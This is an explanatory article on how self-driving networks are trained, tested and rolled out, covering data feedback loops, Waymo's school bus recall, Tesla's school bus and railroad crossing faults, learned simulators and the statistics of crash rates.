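In April 2026, FSD probably drove about a fifth of the Tesla fleet's daily miles, so it would be driving in about a fifth of a random sample of those miles. Tesla has not disclosed FSD's share of its training set.

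A simple calculation shows why the share matters. Let h be how often human drivers commit some fault, fₙ how often version n of the network commits it, and s the share of system-driven clips in the training set. Copying is never perfect, so let e be the extra faults that each round of training adds. Then

fₙ₊₁ = (1 − s) × h + s × fₙ + e

Suppose people pass cyclists too closely 1% of the time, the first network does so 4% of the time, and e is 0.1 percentage points. If half the clips are system-driven, the fault rate settles at 1.2%. If 90% are, it settles at 2%, and much more slowly. With no human driving, the rate starts at 4% and rises by 0.1 points with every version.

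The formula assumes that the developer copies every clip, good or bad. In practice, a developer can discard system-driven clips that ended in a takeover, or grade clips with software, as Waymo does with its Critic. These filters remove only the faults they can detect, so a habit that neither leads drivers to take over nor gets flagged by the grading software will pass from one version to the next.

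Recordings of the network's own driving are still useful because they contain the situations that its driving leads to. But the right actions for those situations have to come from another source, such as the expert in DAgger or the planning software in comma.ai's simulator.

### How other people respond

Road users may also adapt to automated cars. If robotaxis always give way, other drivers may cut in front of them more often, and pedestrians may step out sooner. Later recordings would contain more of both, so the next network would learn from traffic that earlier networks had helped shape. If cars running the new network then began to drive more assertively, people would still be expecting them to give way.

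Public attention shapes the data too, because Tesla often starts labelling projects in response to news reports and viral videos.

### A shrinking supply of failures

Each fix leaves fewer failures to learn from. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a day and its cars detect and upload every failure. At one failure per 10,000 miles, engineers receive 2,000 clips a day. Once they reduce the rate to one per 10 million miles, they receive two a day.

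| One failure every | Clips a day | Time to collect 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 2,000 | 12 hours |
| 100,000 miles | 200 | 5 days |
| 1 million miles | 20 | 50 days |
| 10 million miles | 2 | 500 days |
| 100 million miles | 0.2 | Nearly 14 years |

The remaining clips are also more varied, because engineers usually fix the common faults first. One of the day's two clips might show a fallen power line and the other a horse, and neither might appear again for months. If Mobileye's signal-to-noise formula is right, a situation that is ten times rarer also needs ten times as many examples, so the time needed to collect them grows a hundredfold from one row to the next.

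False alarms also become a bigger problem. If drivers take over once every 100 miles for reasons other than a failure, real failures fall from 1% of all takeovers to 0.001%.

Over 500 days, a company that updates its software every month would collect its 1,000 clips from about 16 versions. The current network might handle many of the situations in those clips well, so engineers would have to replay them to find out which problems remain.

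A developer with few clips can generate variations on each one, as Mobileye does. Manual driving also supplies clips, since human drivers encounter animals and fallen loads however good the network is. But manual driving can't show which of these hazards the new network would mishandle in practice.

### How Waymo repaired its school bus fault

Every US state prohibits passing a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's robotaxis broke this rule repeatedly in late 2025, and the public record of the repair is unusually detailed.

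In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The software already had a feature to stop the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, after the car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. By Waymo's account this had not happened before the release, which makes it a regression, meaning a behaviour that worked in one version and failed in a later one.

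The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

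After a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta, the Austin school district in Texas checked the footage from cameras on its own buses. The district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counts 19 violations by 20 November, or 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that bus drivers had not told the district about any of the violations.

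Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that the updates were in place. They are weak evidence against the updates, because Waymo was still installing them until 17 November. Waymo told Axios that it believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours, including on the buses' light patterns. The data would help if the cars had trouble recognising the signals, but the recall report describes a different problem.

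FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The total had reached 24 by mid-January. Five violations in about eight weeks is a rate of 0.6 a week, which fits Waymo's claim of a "material improvement", but the numbers are small and the period includes the winter holidays.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the January case. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it did the same, but four others had already passed the bus, so the Waymo may not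 have influenced that driver.

This failure differed from the one Waymo had fixed. The car stayed where it was until a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Retraining the network to recognise the signals with more confidence might make such requests for help unnecessary, but the company could also improve the assistants' training or their view of the scene. The board's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

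NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations on 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after an earlier fix was complete. The inquiry will assess whether that fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

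That finding doesn't show that the cars got worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the agency's count after the fix may cover a much longer period. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

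Austin's figures do not settle how Waymo compares with human drivers, either. The district had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers, so Waymo's 24 are a tiny share. In response to this argument, an assistant chief of the district's police said that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because one person meets few school buses and a whole fleet running the same software meets many. But shared software also allows a good repair to reach every car within days, and in Austin the violations continued for at least two months after the repair.

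### Why Tesla's school bus record is harder to trace

Tesla has had trouble with school buses for years. The Dawn Project, a campaign group, ran advertisements during the 2023 and 2024 Super Bowls that showed cars on FSD failing to stop for school buses. In May 2026, two former employees told Reuters they had seen similar clips inside the company, and five described teams working specifically on recognising school buses. Citing the same interviews, Carrier Management reported that FSD had still struggled in recent months to stop for buses picking up or dropping off students.

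The accounts suggest that years of collecting and labelling examples had not fully solved the problem. They can't show whether the failures became rarer, or whether the early and late ones had the same cause. In a short video, a version that failed to detect the stop arm in 2023 would look much the same as one that stopped but set off too soon in 2026.

Human supervision makes FSD's failures harder for outsiders to track. If an attentive driver brakes for the bus, the failure appears only in Tesla's data, as a takeover. If the driver doesn't brake, the district sends the citation to the car's registered owner, and the bus camera's picture doesn't show whether FSD was on. Waymo owns its cars and they have no human driver, so each citation can be attributed to the software.

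### Railroad crossings

Tesla also had a labelling project on FSD's failures to stop at railroad crossings. In October 2025, the federal regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million cars with FSD. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and also planned to examine FSD's behaviour near railroad crossings. These figures come from a story by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reposted by 新浪汽车 as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

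Failures at railroad crossings continued in 2026. *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, describes a Tesla on FSD that drove through a lowered gate in West Covina, California, in March without braking. A month later, a car in Texas broke a gate seconds before a train arrived, and its owner had to accelerate across the tracks. NBC News had earlier counted more than 40 cases.

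In August, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 14.3.7, then the newest release, approached a railroad crossing at 9 miles an hour with the lights flashing and a train in view. It slowed, then tried to cross, and the driver braked (Lambert 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). Tesla had claimed in its notes for version 14.3 that the software was better at handling unusual objects that hang or lean into the car's path. Lambert argues that this should include a lowered gate or a moving train, though the quoted wording does not mention crossings.

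Copying human drivers may make this fault hard to remove. Usually no train is coming, so most recordings show a driver crossing the tracks without stopping. Engineers have to find the few recordings with flashing lights and give them enough weight in training. A trigger could find them fairly easily because the lights and gates look much alike from one crossing to the next, so it is more surprising that the failures have persisted.

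The cases show that the fault persisted through several releases, but not how often it occurs. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many active crossings FSD handles correctly each day. It is also unclear which release first included the results of the labelling project, so a before-and-after comparison is impossible.

### Updates that make something worse

Modular software can also regress, as Waymo's August release showed, but in that case engineers could identify the two features that interacted. In an end-to-end network, the same parameters contribute to many behaviours, so new training clips of one situation can change how the car drives in others. Suppose a network has 1,000 distinct behaviours and each has an independent 1% chance of getting noticeably worse in a release. On average, ten will get worse, and the chance that none does is about one in 23,000.

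Two former Tesla employees told Reuters that while they were preparing for the Austin launch in 2025, each FSD update improved some behaviours and worsened others. Screens in the Utah office showed the miles between driver interventions. One former employee quoted in Carrier Management said the number "would go up and down like the stock market", without consistent improvement.

These are recollections without figures, and they predate versions 14 and 15. Some of the movement could also have come from drivers using FSD on different roads, or from chance. If the cars tracked by such a display drive 10,000 miles a week and average 25 interventions, the weekly count will often vary between 20 and 30 by chance alone. The display would then show between 333 and 500 miles per intervention with no change in the software.

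Elon Musk has described the trend very differently. In January 2025 Musk wrote "This is what exponential improvement looks like" about figures from a website where volunteers report their FSD drives. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, gives the details:

| Miles per critical intervention | Version 12.5 | Version 13.2 | Improvement |
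|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 85 | 724 | 8.5-fold |
| Cities | 21 | 40 | 1.9-fold |

Musk cited only the highway figure. Part of that gain came from a design change. Early builds of version 12.5 still used hand-written code on highways, which Tesla replaced with an end-to-end network in late September 2024. The improvement from that point was much more linear. Version 13.2 also ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, so the two columns differ in hardware as well as software.

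The tracker relies on volunteers, who decide whether to take part, which drives to report and what counts as critical. Those who know where the system fails may avoid those places or take over early. But the tracker uses roughly the same method for each version and lists city driving separately, so it is more informative than an improvement factor without a baseline, such as Tesla's 25-fold claim for version 15. The near-doubling in cities is compatible with the employees' account, since a network can improve on average while particular behaviours get worse.

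### Special preparation for Austin

Tesla trained its software specifically for its most prominent public demonstrations. Before the company showed its Cybercab prototypes at a Hollywood film studio in October 2024, staff drove the route from 6 p.m. until dawn every night for weeks. Labellers spent hundreds of hours annotating kerbs and road markings in the resulting video, two of them told Reuters.

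The Austin robotaxi launch of June 2025 involved the same kind of work on a larger scale. Carrier Management reports that Tesla spent months filming traffic lights, signs and other features in the small service area. One former employee said Tesla had limited the area so that it could train the cars on particular manoeuvres on particular streets, and added, "You can't get creative outside of that." Labellers annotated the video so that the software could handle difficult situations in the area, such as picking up passengers and responding to emergency vehicles. The Utah labelling staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch.

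Musk told investors in January 2025 that the robotaxis would use a "generalized AI solution" that did not need high-precision local maps. The statement may be literally true, because labelled training video is not a map that the car consults while driving. But a network trained intensively on a few streets will probably drive better there than elsewhere, much as networks scored better on NAVSIM scenes from roads they had trained on.

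Waymo also maps each city before starting service there, and thorough local preparation makes sense for robotaxis that never leave a defined area. But because of that preparation, a good record in Austin is weak evidence of how the same network would drive a customer's car in a town where Tesla has done no such work. Four of the former employees thought expanding safely could take years. Tesla has since expanded the service to other cities but has not disclosed how much local training each new area required.

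## Testing a new network before release

Each release can undo earlier fixes, so developers test a candidate network before customers get it. They can score it on stored clips, run it in shadow mode, let it drive in a simulator or on a test track, and release it to a small group of cars. Only the small release shows how the network drives in ordinary traffic, but it also exposes the public to the network's mistakes.

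### Test sets balanced away from routine driving

Nearly any candidate network would do well on what Elluswamy called "boring highway driving" in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, so Tesla balances its evaluation set so that such driving doesn't make up most of it. Elluswamy described this balancing as extremely important but very tedious.

Nvidia held back 5,000 clips to check the learned simulator described in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). It balanced them across categories such as cyclists, pushchairs, trailers, fog, tunnels, railroad crossings and accident scenes. Its engineers find clips with a search tool that combines captions, visual similarity, the car's path and detected objects. A developer could balance a test set for driving networks in the same way.

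Balancing makes rare weaknesses visible, but the average score then no longer describes ordinary driving. To estimate how often a candidate would fail on the road, the developer has to weight each category by how common it is:

road failure rate = Σ (share of driving × failure rate in that category)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the clips in a test set show motorways and half show railroad crossings with flashing lights. On the road, only one clip in 100,000 shows such a crossing. The current network fails on 0.1% of the motorway clips and 10% of the crossing clips, while a candidate fails on 0.2% and 5%. The average failure rate on the test set falls from about 5% to 2.6%, but the failure rate on the road doubles. The candidate might still be safer, because a failure at a crossing is more likely to kill someone. Developers therefore need the results for each category and a judgement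 of how serious the failures are.

Each category also needs enough clips. A candidate that passes all 300 clips in a category could still plausibly fail 1% of the time.

When a candidate network fails, Tesla's engineers can have the same network output the objects, traffic lights and road edges it detected, or an explanation in words. These outputs can show whether it missed a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and planned badly. They can't replace a test of the driving, since Elluswamy noted that only the control actions matter in the car. Scoring those actions against a recording may not predict how well the network drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving scores.

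### How repeated use wears out a test set

A network's test score depends partly on which clips happen to be chosen. If a network would pass 90% of all possible clips, its score on 1,000 random ones typically varies by about one percentage point. If a developer tests 20 equally good networks like this, each on a different random 1,000 clips, and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 91.8% on average, even though the network is no better than the others. Testing all 20 on the same clips reduces this effect, because similar networks tend to fail on the same clips.

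Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how misleading the scores can be. If a developer picks k networks before looking at any results and tests them on n independent clips, then with 95% probability every score is within this distance of the true pass rate:

√(ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n))

Testing many networks does little harm by itself. With 1,000 clips, the limit rises from 4.3 percentage points for one network to 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000.

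The formula no longer applies once the results influence what the developer tries next, as they do when engineers fix failures. Suppose a network fails on 100 of the 1,000 clips. Engineers retrain it on fleet video that resembles those clips, without using the clips themselves, until it passes 90 of the 100. The failure rate on the test set is now 1%, but the true rate could be 5%, because the retraining may have removed only half the failures on new clips of the same kinds.

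Separating the training and test clips prevents a more direct kind of leak. Naumann and colleagues separated theirs by place, but separating them by time matters too. Ten cars might pass the same overturned lorry within an hour, and a random split could put some of their clips in the training set and the rest in the test set. Using only test clips that are newer than every training clip prevents this. It also tests the network on recent roadworks and on any traffic the last release has helped to shape.

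Neither kind of separation stops engineers from tuning a network to the test set. To prevent this, a company can keep a sealed test set, which a separate team uses only for release decisions. The engineers never see the clips or learn which ones the network failed on. If the team reports only "pass" or "fail", the formula still gives a useful guarantee. Over 12 releases, engineers responding to these results could submit at most 4,095 different networks (2¹² − 1) across all possible sequences of results, so k is 4,095. With 10,000 clips, the limit is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single test.

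A sealed set takes a lot of work to maintain. When a candidate network fails, engineers need to look at the failed clips to fix the problem, and they then have to move those clips to the ordinary test set and add new ones to the sealed set. Elluswamy did not mention a sealed set in his talk.

### What shadow mode leaves out

In shadow mode, the candidate network processes live images on the car's own computer but doesn't control the car. Engineers can use this mode to find problems such as slow processing on older hardware, and to count how often the network would react needlessly. If it would have braked hard 50 times where the driver carried on without incident, most of that braking would probably have been unnecessary.

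Engineers can sometimes calculate what would have happened if the candidate network had been driving. Suppose a driver hits a stationary object at 30 miles an hour, and the candidate would have started braking half a second earlier. The car would have stopped 6.7 metres sooner. Engineers can calculate this because the object would not have moved in response to the earlier braking.

People respond to what a car does, however. If a driver waits for a pedestrian when the candidate network would have driven on, the recording can't show whether the pedestrian would have stepped out. As in any open-loop test, the candidate's errors also never build up, because its outputs don't control the car.

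Judging one policy from data that another policy collected is called off-policy evaluation. A common method, which Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, describe briefly, is to give more weight to recordings in which the driver happened to do what the candidate would have done. For a single decision, the weight is

(probability that the candidate takes the action) / (probability that the driver takes it)

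If the candidate would always drive on, but drivers drove on in only one of 1,000 similar situations, that one recording has to represent all 1,000. If no driver drove on, there is no recording to weight. The problem grows with each decision because the weights multiply. If drivers make the candidate's choice half the time at each of ten decisions, only about one recording in 1,000 matches the candidate at all ten.

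### Simulators learned from driving video

A developer can find out what would have happened by letting the candidate network drive in a learned simulator. The recordings that train the driving network can also train the simulator, which takes the driver's action as an input and learns to predict the next images. Elluswamy pointed out that this data costs almost nothing and doesn't have to show good driving, because the simulator also has to show the results of bad driving.

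Tesla's simulator generates the views of all eight cameras at once. In Elluswamy's talk, a person steered through six minutes of generated video and tried to confuse the simulator by driving onto the kerb.

Tesla also uses the simulator to replay old failures. In one year-old case, the car had passed perhaps too close to a pedestrian. When a newer network drove the same scene, it began to move over as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that simulators can give different results on repeated runs, so a single successful replay is weak evidence that a failure is fixed. A network that still fails one run in five will pass a single replay 80% of the time but has only about a 1% chance of passing 20 in a row. If engineers have trained the network on that event, they also need to test it on variations, such as a pedestrian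 who steps out half a second later.

Engineers can also insert hazards that never happened. Elluswamy showed a recording in which a vehicle stayed in its lane, and an altered version in which the same vehicle cut across in front of the Tesla. The other vehicles moved exactly as before, which makes the two versions easy to compare, but on a real road some of those drivers would probably have braked or swerved.

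Nvidia's OmniDreams generates camera images for testing a driving network. Nvidia trained it on about 21,500 hours of video from 15 countries. During a test, the driving network proposes a path, and a separate simulator called AlpaSim updates the positions of the car and other road users. OmniDreams then generates the next camera images from a simple drawing of the new scene with lane lines and boxes, a text description of the weather and light, and its own recent images. Engineers can change the weather by editing the text, or add an animal to the first image.

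OmniDreams generates images in short batches, so driving networks in Nvidia's tests could replan only every 533 milliseconds. A car at 30 miles an hour travels seven metres in that time, and a network that normally replans ten times a second might react sooner on the road. The video also becomes less realistic as a run continues. Nvidia measured this with the Fréchet Video Distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real video are more alike. The distance rose from 96 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268 in the last five.

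Waymo (2026) built its simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and adapted the model to generate lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's path in a recorded drive to test, for example, whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. Shadow mode leaves such questions open. Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of how often the simulator's results are correct in such cases.

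The British company Wayve has moved its GAIA simulators in the same direction. *GAIA-2* (2025) generated video from several cameras and gave engineers control over the scene. GAIA-3 is meant for evaluation and can recreate a scene as a different vehicle's cameras would record it, which is useful because Wayve supplies several carmakers. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claims that early results closely mirror real driving and that five times fewer synthetic tests have to be rejected, but neither claim comes with a correlation or an error rate. According to EVMagz, Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether such simulators are suitable for formal safety evaluation, in a project funded by the British government.

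### How closely simulated driving matches the road

Realistic video does not guarantee a valid test. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned simulator is itself an untested network. It learned what follows from the actions that drivers took, so its predictions are least reliable for actions they rarely took, and a bad candidate network may choose those actions.

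Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a simulator, numbered 0 to 4. At level 0, the video looks right. At level 1, different actions lead to different outcomes. At level 2, the simulator has stated limits and gives no results outside them. At level 3, engineers can tell the simulator's errors from the driving network's. Only at level 4 has someone shown that good results in the simulator predict good results on the road. When the team tested two academic simulators, Vista and Epona, the one with the more realistic video was worse at following the commanded actions. This shows that video quality is a poor substitute for the higher levels, though two simulators are too few to establish a general rule.

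The best published evidence that simulated driving matches real driving comes from Luo and colleagues at Nvidia. They recreated 138 real episodes at junctions and 75 on curves in a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, with the same driving policy in control as on the road. They then compared the car's nearest distance to another vehicle and its average distance from the centre of the lane. The correlation between road and simulator was above 0.9 for both measures, and 0.995 for the nearest distance at junctions.

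A correlation this high lets a developer use simulation to reduce road testing. Luo and colleagues ran hundreds of additional recorded scenes in the simulator. If these scenes gave a lower average distance than the simulated versions of the road episodes, the road episodes had probably been unusually easy, and the method lowers the road average to compensate. With n paired episodes, k additional simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate shrinks to this fraction of its original value:

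1 − (k / (k + n)) × ρ²

With road tests alone, a developer would have needed 807 episodes to estimate the nearest distance at junctions as precisely as with 138 episodes and a simulator. Using the simulator therefore reduced the number of road episodes needed by 83%.

The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues state that it may not capture rare dangerous failures. The agreement was also shown for only one policy. After a release, the network may get into situations where the simulator is less accurate, so the developer would need new road episodes to check it. The correlation can also be low. The team found a correlation of only 0.07 between a four-legged robot's speed errors in simulation and in reality, and using the simulator directly barely helped.

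Other comparisons found larger differences. *DecoupleGS* (2026) gave the driving network UniAD real images and then versions of the same scenes from four simulators:

| Images | Average path error | Minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

UniAD did worse with all four than with real images, and RealEngine increased its error by half. This open-loop comparison comes from the paper that introduced DecoupleGS. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports a small closed-loop experiment that ran one driving system three times each on a real road, in a standard simulator and in a simulator with reconstructed images. The system completed every run with the reconstructed images but none in the standard simulator. A developer using only the standard simulator might have rejected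 a network that could drive the route.

Nvidia's evidence for OmniDreams is weaker. Over 501 scenes, four driving networks ranked in the same order in OmniDreams as in NuRec, Nvidia's reconstruction-based simulator. Nvidia treats NuRec as a stand-in for real roads, and counted collisions only when the car was within four metres of its recorded path, where NuRec is most accurate. Three of the four networks were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The fourth, which ranked first, was built from OmniDreams.

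Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks and robotaxis, reports the highest figure. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, claims a "realism score" of 99.7% in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waabi measures realism by recreating real scenarios in simulation and comparing how the vehicle drives in each real scenario and its simulated copy. The company argues that comparing overall statistics is not enough. For example, if a truck brakes hard in ten scenes on the road and in ten different scenes in the simulator, the totals match although the simulator was wrong about all 20. Even with Waabi's method, a high average over mostly routine scenes could hide large errors in the few that end in a crash. Axios notes that other companies do not share similar measurements.

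### Crashes that simulators fail to generate

Almost all recorded driving ends safely, even when it becomes dangerous for a moment. A simulator trained on it may learn that dangerous situations end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this on dashcam video of 100 real crashes. Each simulator received an image from shortly before the crash and the path the car then took, and had to generate what happened next. Even when the image came from half a second before impact, the academic simulator Vista generated a collision in only 9 of the 100 scenes, and GEM, another academic simulator, in only 12.

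In the videos without a crash, the car most often slowed or stopped, even though its given path led into the collision. In others, the vehicle ahead kept pace so that the gap never closed, or a van vanished.

The researchers then trained their own simulator on videos of routine driving and crashes, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users.

| | Vista | GEM | Trained with crash videos |
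|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions generated half a second before a real crash | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions in safe clips from the same video collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |

On safe clips from nuScenes, all three simulators had false collision rates of 1% or less. The new simulator had an advantage in the crash test because its training videos came from the same collection as the test videos. But that advantage doesn't explain why the other two so often changed the car's path or removed a vehicle.

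The team also tested how this affects decisions. In six trials on a controlled route in Wisconsin, they drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy that crossed the road on a wheeled cart. For each of several moments, the simulators generated what would happen if the van braked and if it drove on, and a scoring formula picked the better option. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the formula correctly chose braking in every case with the new simulator, but in only 30% of cases with Vista. Before the dummy moved, the formula correctly chose driving on in every case with Vista, but chose unnecessary braking in 10% of cases with the new simulator.

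Something similar happens with walking robots. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 rows of data that included no falls. At most 0.2% of their simulated episodes ended in a fall, yet policies trained in them did fall. Another version trained on the same data made the opposite mistake and predicted a fall in every episode. A simulator trained on data without failures has no basis for predicting them correctly, and may predict too few or too many.

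These were academic systems trained on small datasets. Tesla's fleet has recorded real crashes, and the company could train its simulator on them if its software identifies them reliably, which it has not always done. The more general problem is that Tesla trains its driving network and its simulator on video from the same fleet. If no trigger ever uploaded video of a certain kind of near miss, the driving network hasn't learned to handle it, and the simulator may be unable to generate it, in which case the candidate would pass without being tested on it.

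Even the simulator trained with crash videos could not measure a crash rate directly. Suppose a candidate network would crash in 100 of 100,000 scenes. If the simulator generated 86% of those crashes and false collisions in 1% of the safe scenes, it would show 1,085 crashes, 999 of them false. Engineers could review these to find real faults, but they could not use the total as an estimate of the candidate's crash rate.

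Critics quoted by Axios object to the whole approach. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, said: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, warned that using simulated data to both build and validate world models will lead to deaths. Waymo responded by pointing to its low crash rate on public roads. That rate is evidence about Waymo's whole development process, but it doesn't show which simulated results were correct.

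### Independent simulators and test tracks

Data from outside the fleet can reduce the shared blind spot. Waymo argues that its simulator can generate events that no Waymo car has recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. This training helps the simulator show what such things look like, but it gives less assurance about how they behave near a car, since few videos show that.

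Developers can also base test scenarios on records of real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses a small library of these records to steer simulated traffic into similar conflicts. The resulting scenarios showed clearer differences in safety between five driving systems than ordinary nuScenes scenes did.

A physics-based simulator can produce a crash without crash footage. It calculates where each vehicle is, how fast it can brake and whether two solid objects touch, so a van can't vanish just before impact. The failed runs in the *Cam2Sim* experiment suggest that its weakness is its images. Nvidia combines the two approaches by using AlpaSim to determine where everything is and OmniDreams only to generate the images. But engineers or another network still have to determine how the simulated people behave.

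A second simulator helps most if different people built it from different data. If two simulators each miss 10% of the dangerous cases independently, only 1% of those cases will be missed by both. If they were trained on the same video, they may miss nearly the same 10%.

On a test track, the brakes, tyres and cameras are real, and engineers can repeat a dangerous event with a dummy, but they can stage only a few kinds of event. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a way to stage more. A real truck drives on a closed track while an onboard simulator alters its sensor readings to add simulated vehicles, which react to the truck. This tests the real truck's response to a sudden cut-in without endangering anyone. Any errors in how the simulator models other drivers still affect the test.

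### Releasing to a few cars first

In a staged rollout, a company sends the new network to a small group, such as employees or early-access customers, and adds more cars if no serious problem appears. How much the company learns depends on how far those cars drive. The table shows the chance that a fault occurs at least once in a week, assuming each car drives 210 miles that week with the new network.

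| The fault occurs once every | 1,000 cars | 50,000 cars | 1 million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 million miles | 19% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 million miles | 0.2% | 10% | 88% |

A small group of cars that gets the release first can reveal a common regression within days, but a fault that happens once in 100 million miles will usually appear only after the wide release. Someone also has to notice the fault, or a trigger has to upload video of it. Waymo's school bus fault, for example, produced no known case in the weeks when only part of the fleet had the faulty release.

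Early-access customers may also supervise more attentively than other owners, which can make a release look safer than it will be for everyone else. To reduce this bias, a company can give the update to a random selection of eligible cars and compare them over the same weeks with cars that keep the old version, so that weather and traffic affect both groups alike. The updated cars still share the road with pedestrians and other drivers who did not agree to take part, so the company needs to be able to stop the rollout and restore the old version quickly.

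## What road miles and crash rates can prove

Once a release reaches the whole fleet, the main evidence about its safety is how often its cars crash. We can use the number of miles and crashes to set a limit on the true crash rate, but that limit applies only to the software, roads and supervision in use when those miles were driven, all of which keep changing in a data flywheel.

### Miles without a failure

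Suppose failures happen independently, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

P(no failure in n miles) = e^(−λn)

If the true rate λ is (ln 20)/n, or about 3/n, the chance of a clean record over n miles is 5%. A higher rate would make that chance smaller, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet must cover 3 / (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.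 Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Less severe outcomes are more common, so a fleet can show that it matches the human rate for them much sooner. The table uses RAND's figure for deaths and, for the other outcomes, the human crash rates that Waymo publishes for the areas where its robotaxis drive.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to match it |
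|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

### Tesla's driverless miles in 2026

In July 2026 Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", Compton reported. Even with no crashes at all, the upper limit on their crash rate would be about one per 127,000 miles. A driver at the human rate in the table has an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, and would cover 380,000 miles without one about a quarter of the time.

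*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, counts three driverless crashes a month in federal reports from May to July. Some may have been trivial, since robotaxi operators must report any contact that causes damage. But "notable" has no standard definition, so Tesla could decide afterwards which incidents qualified.

Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October. The only source here for its totals is DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief and therefore a weak source. According to the brief, the robotaxis had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October, with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over that distance.

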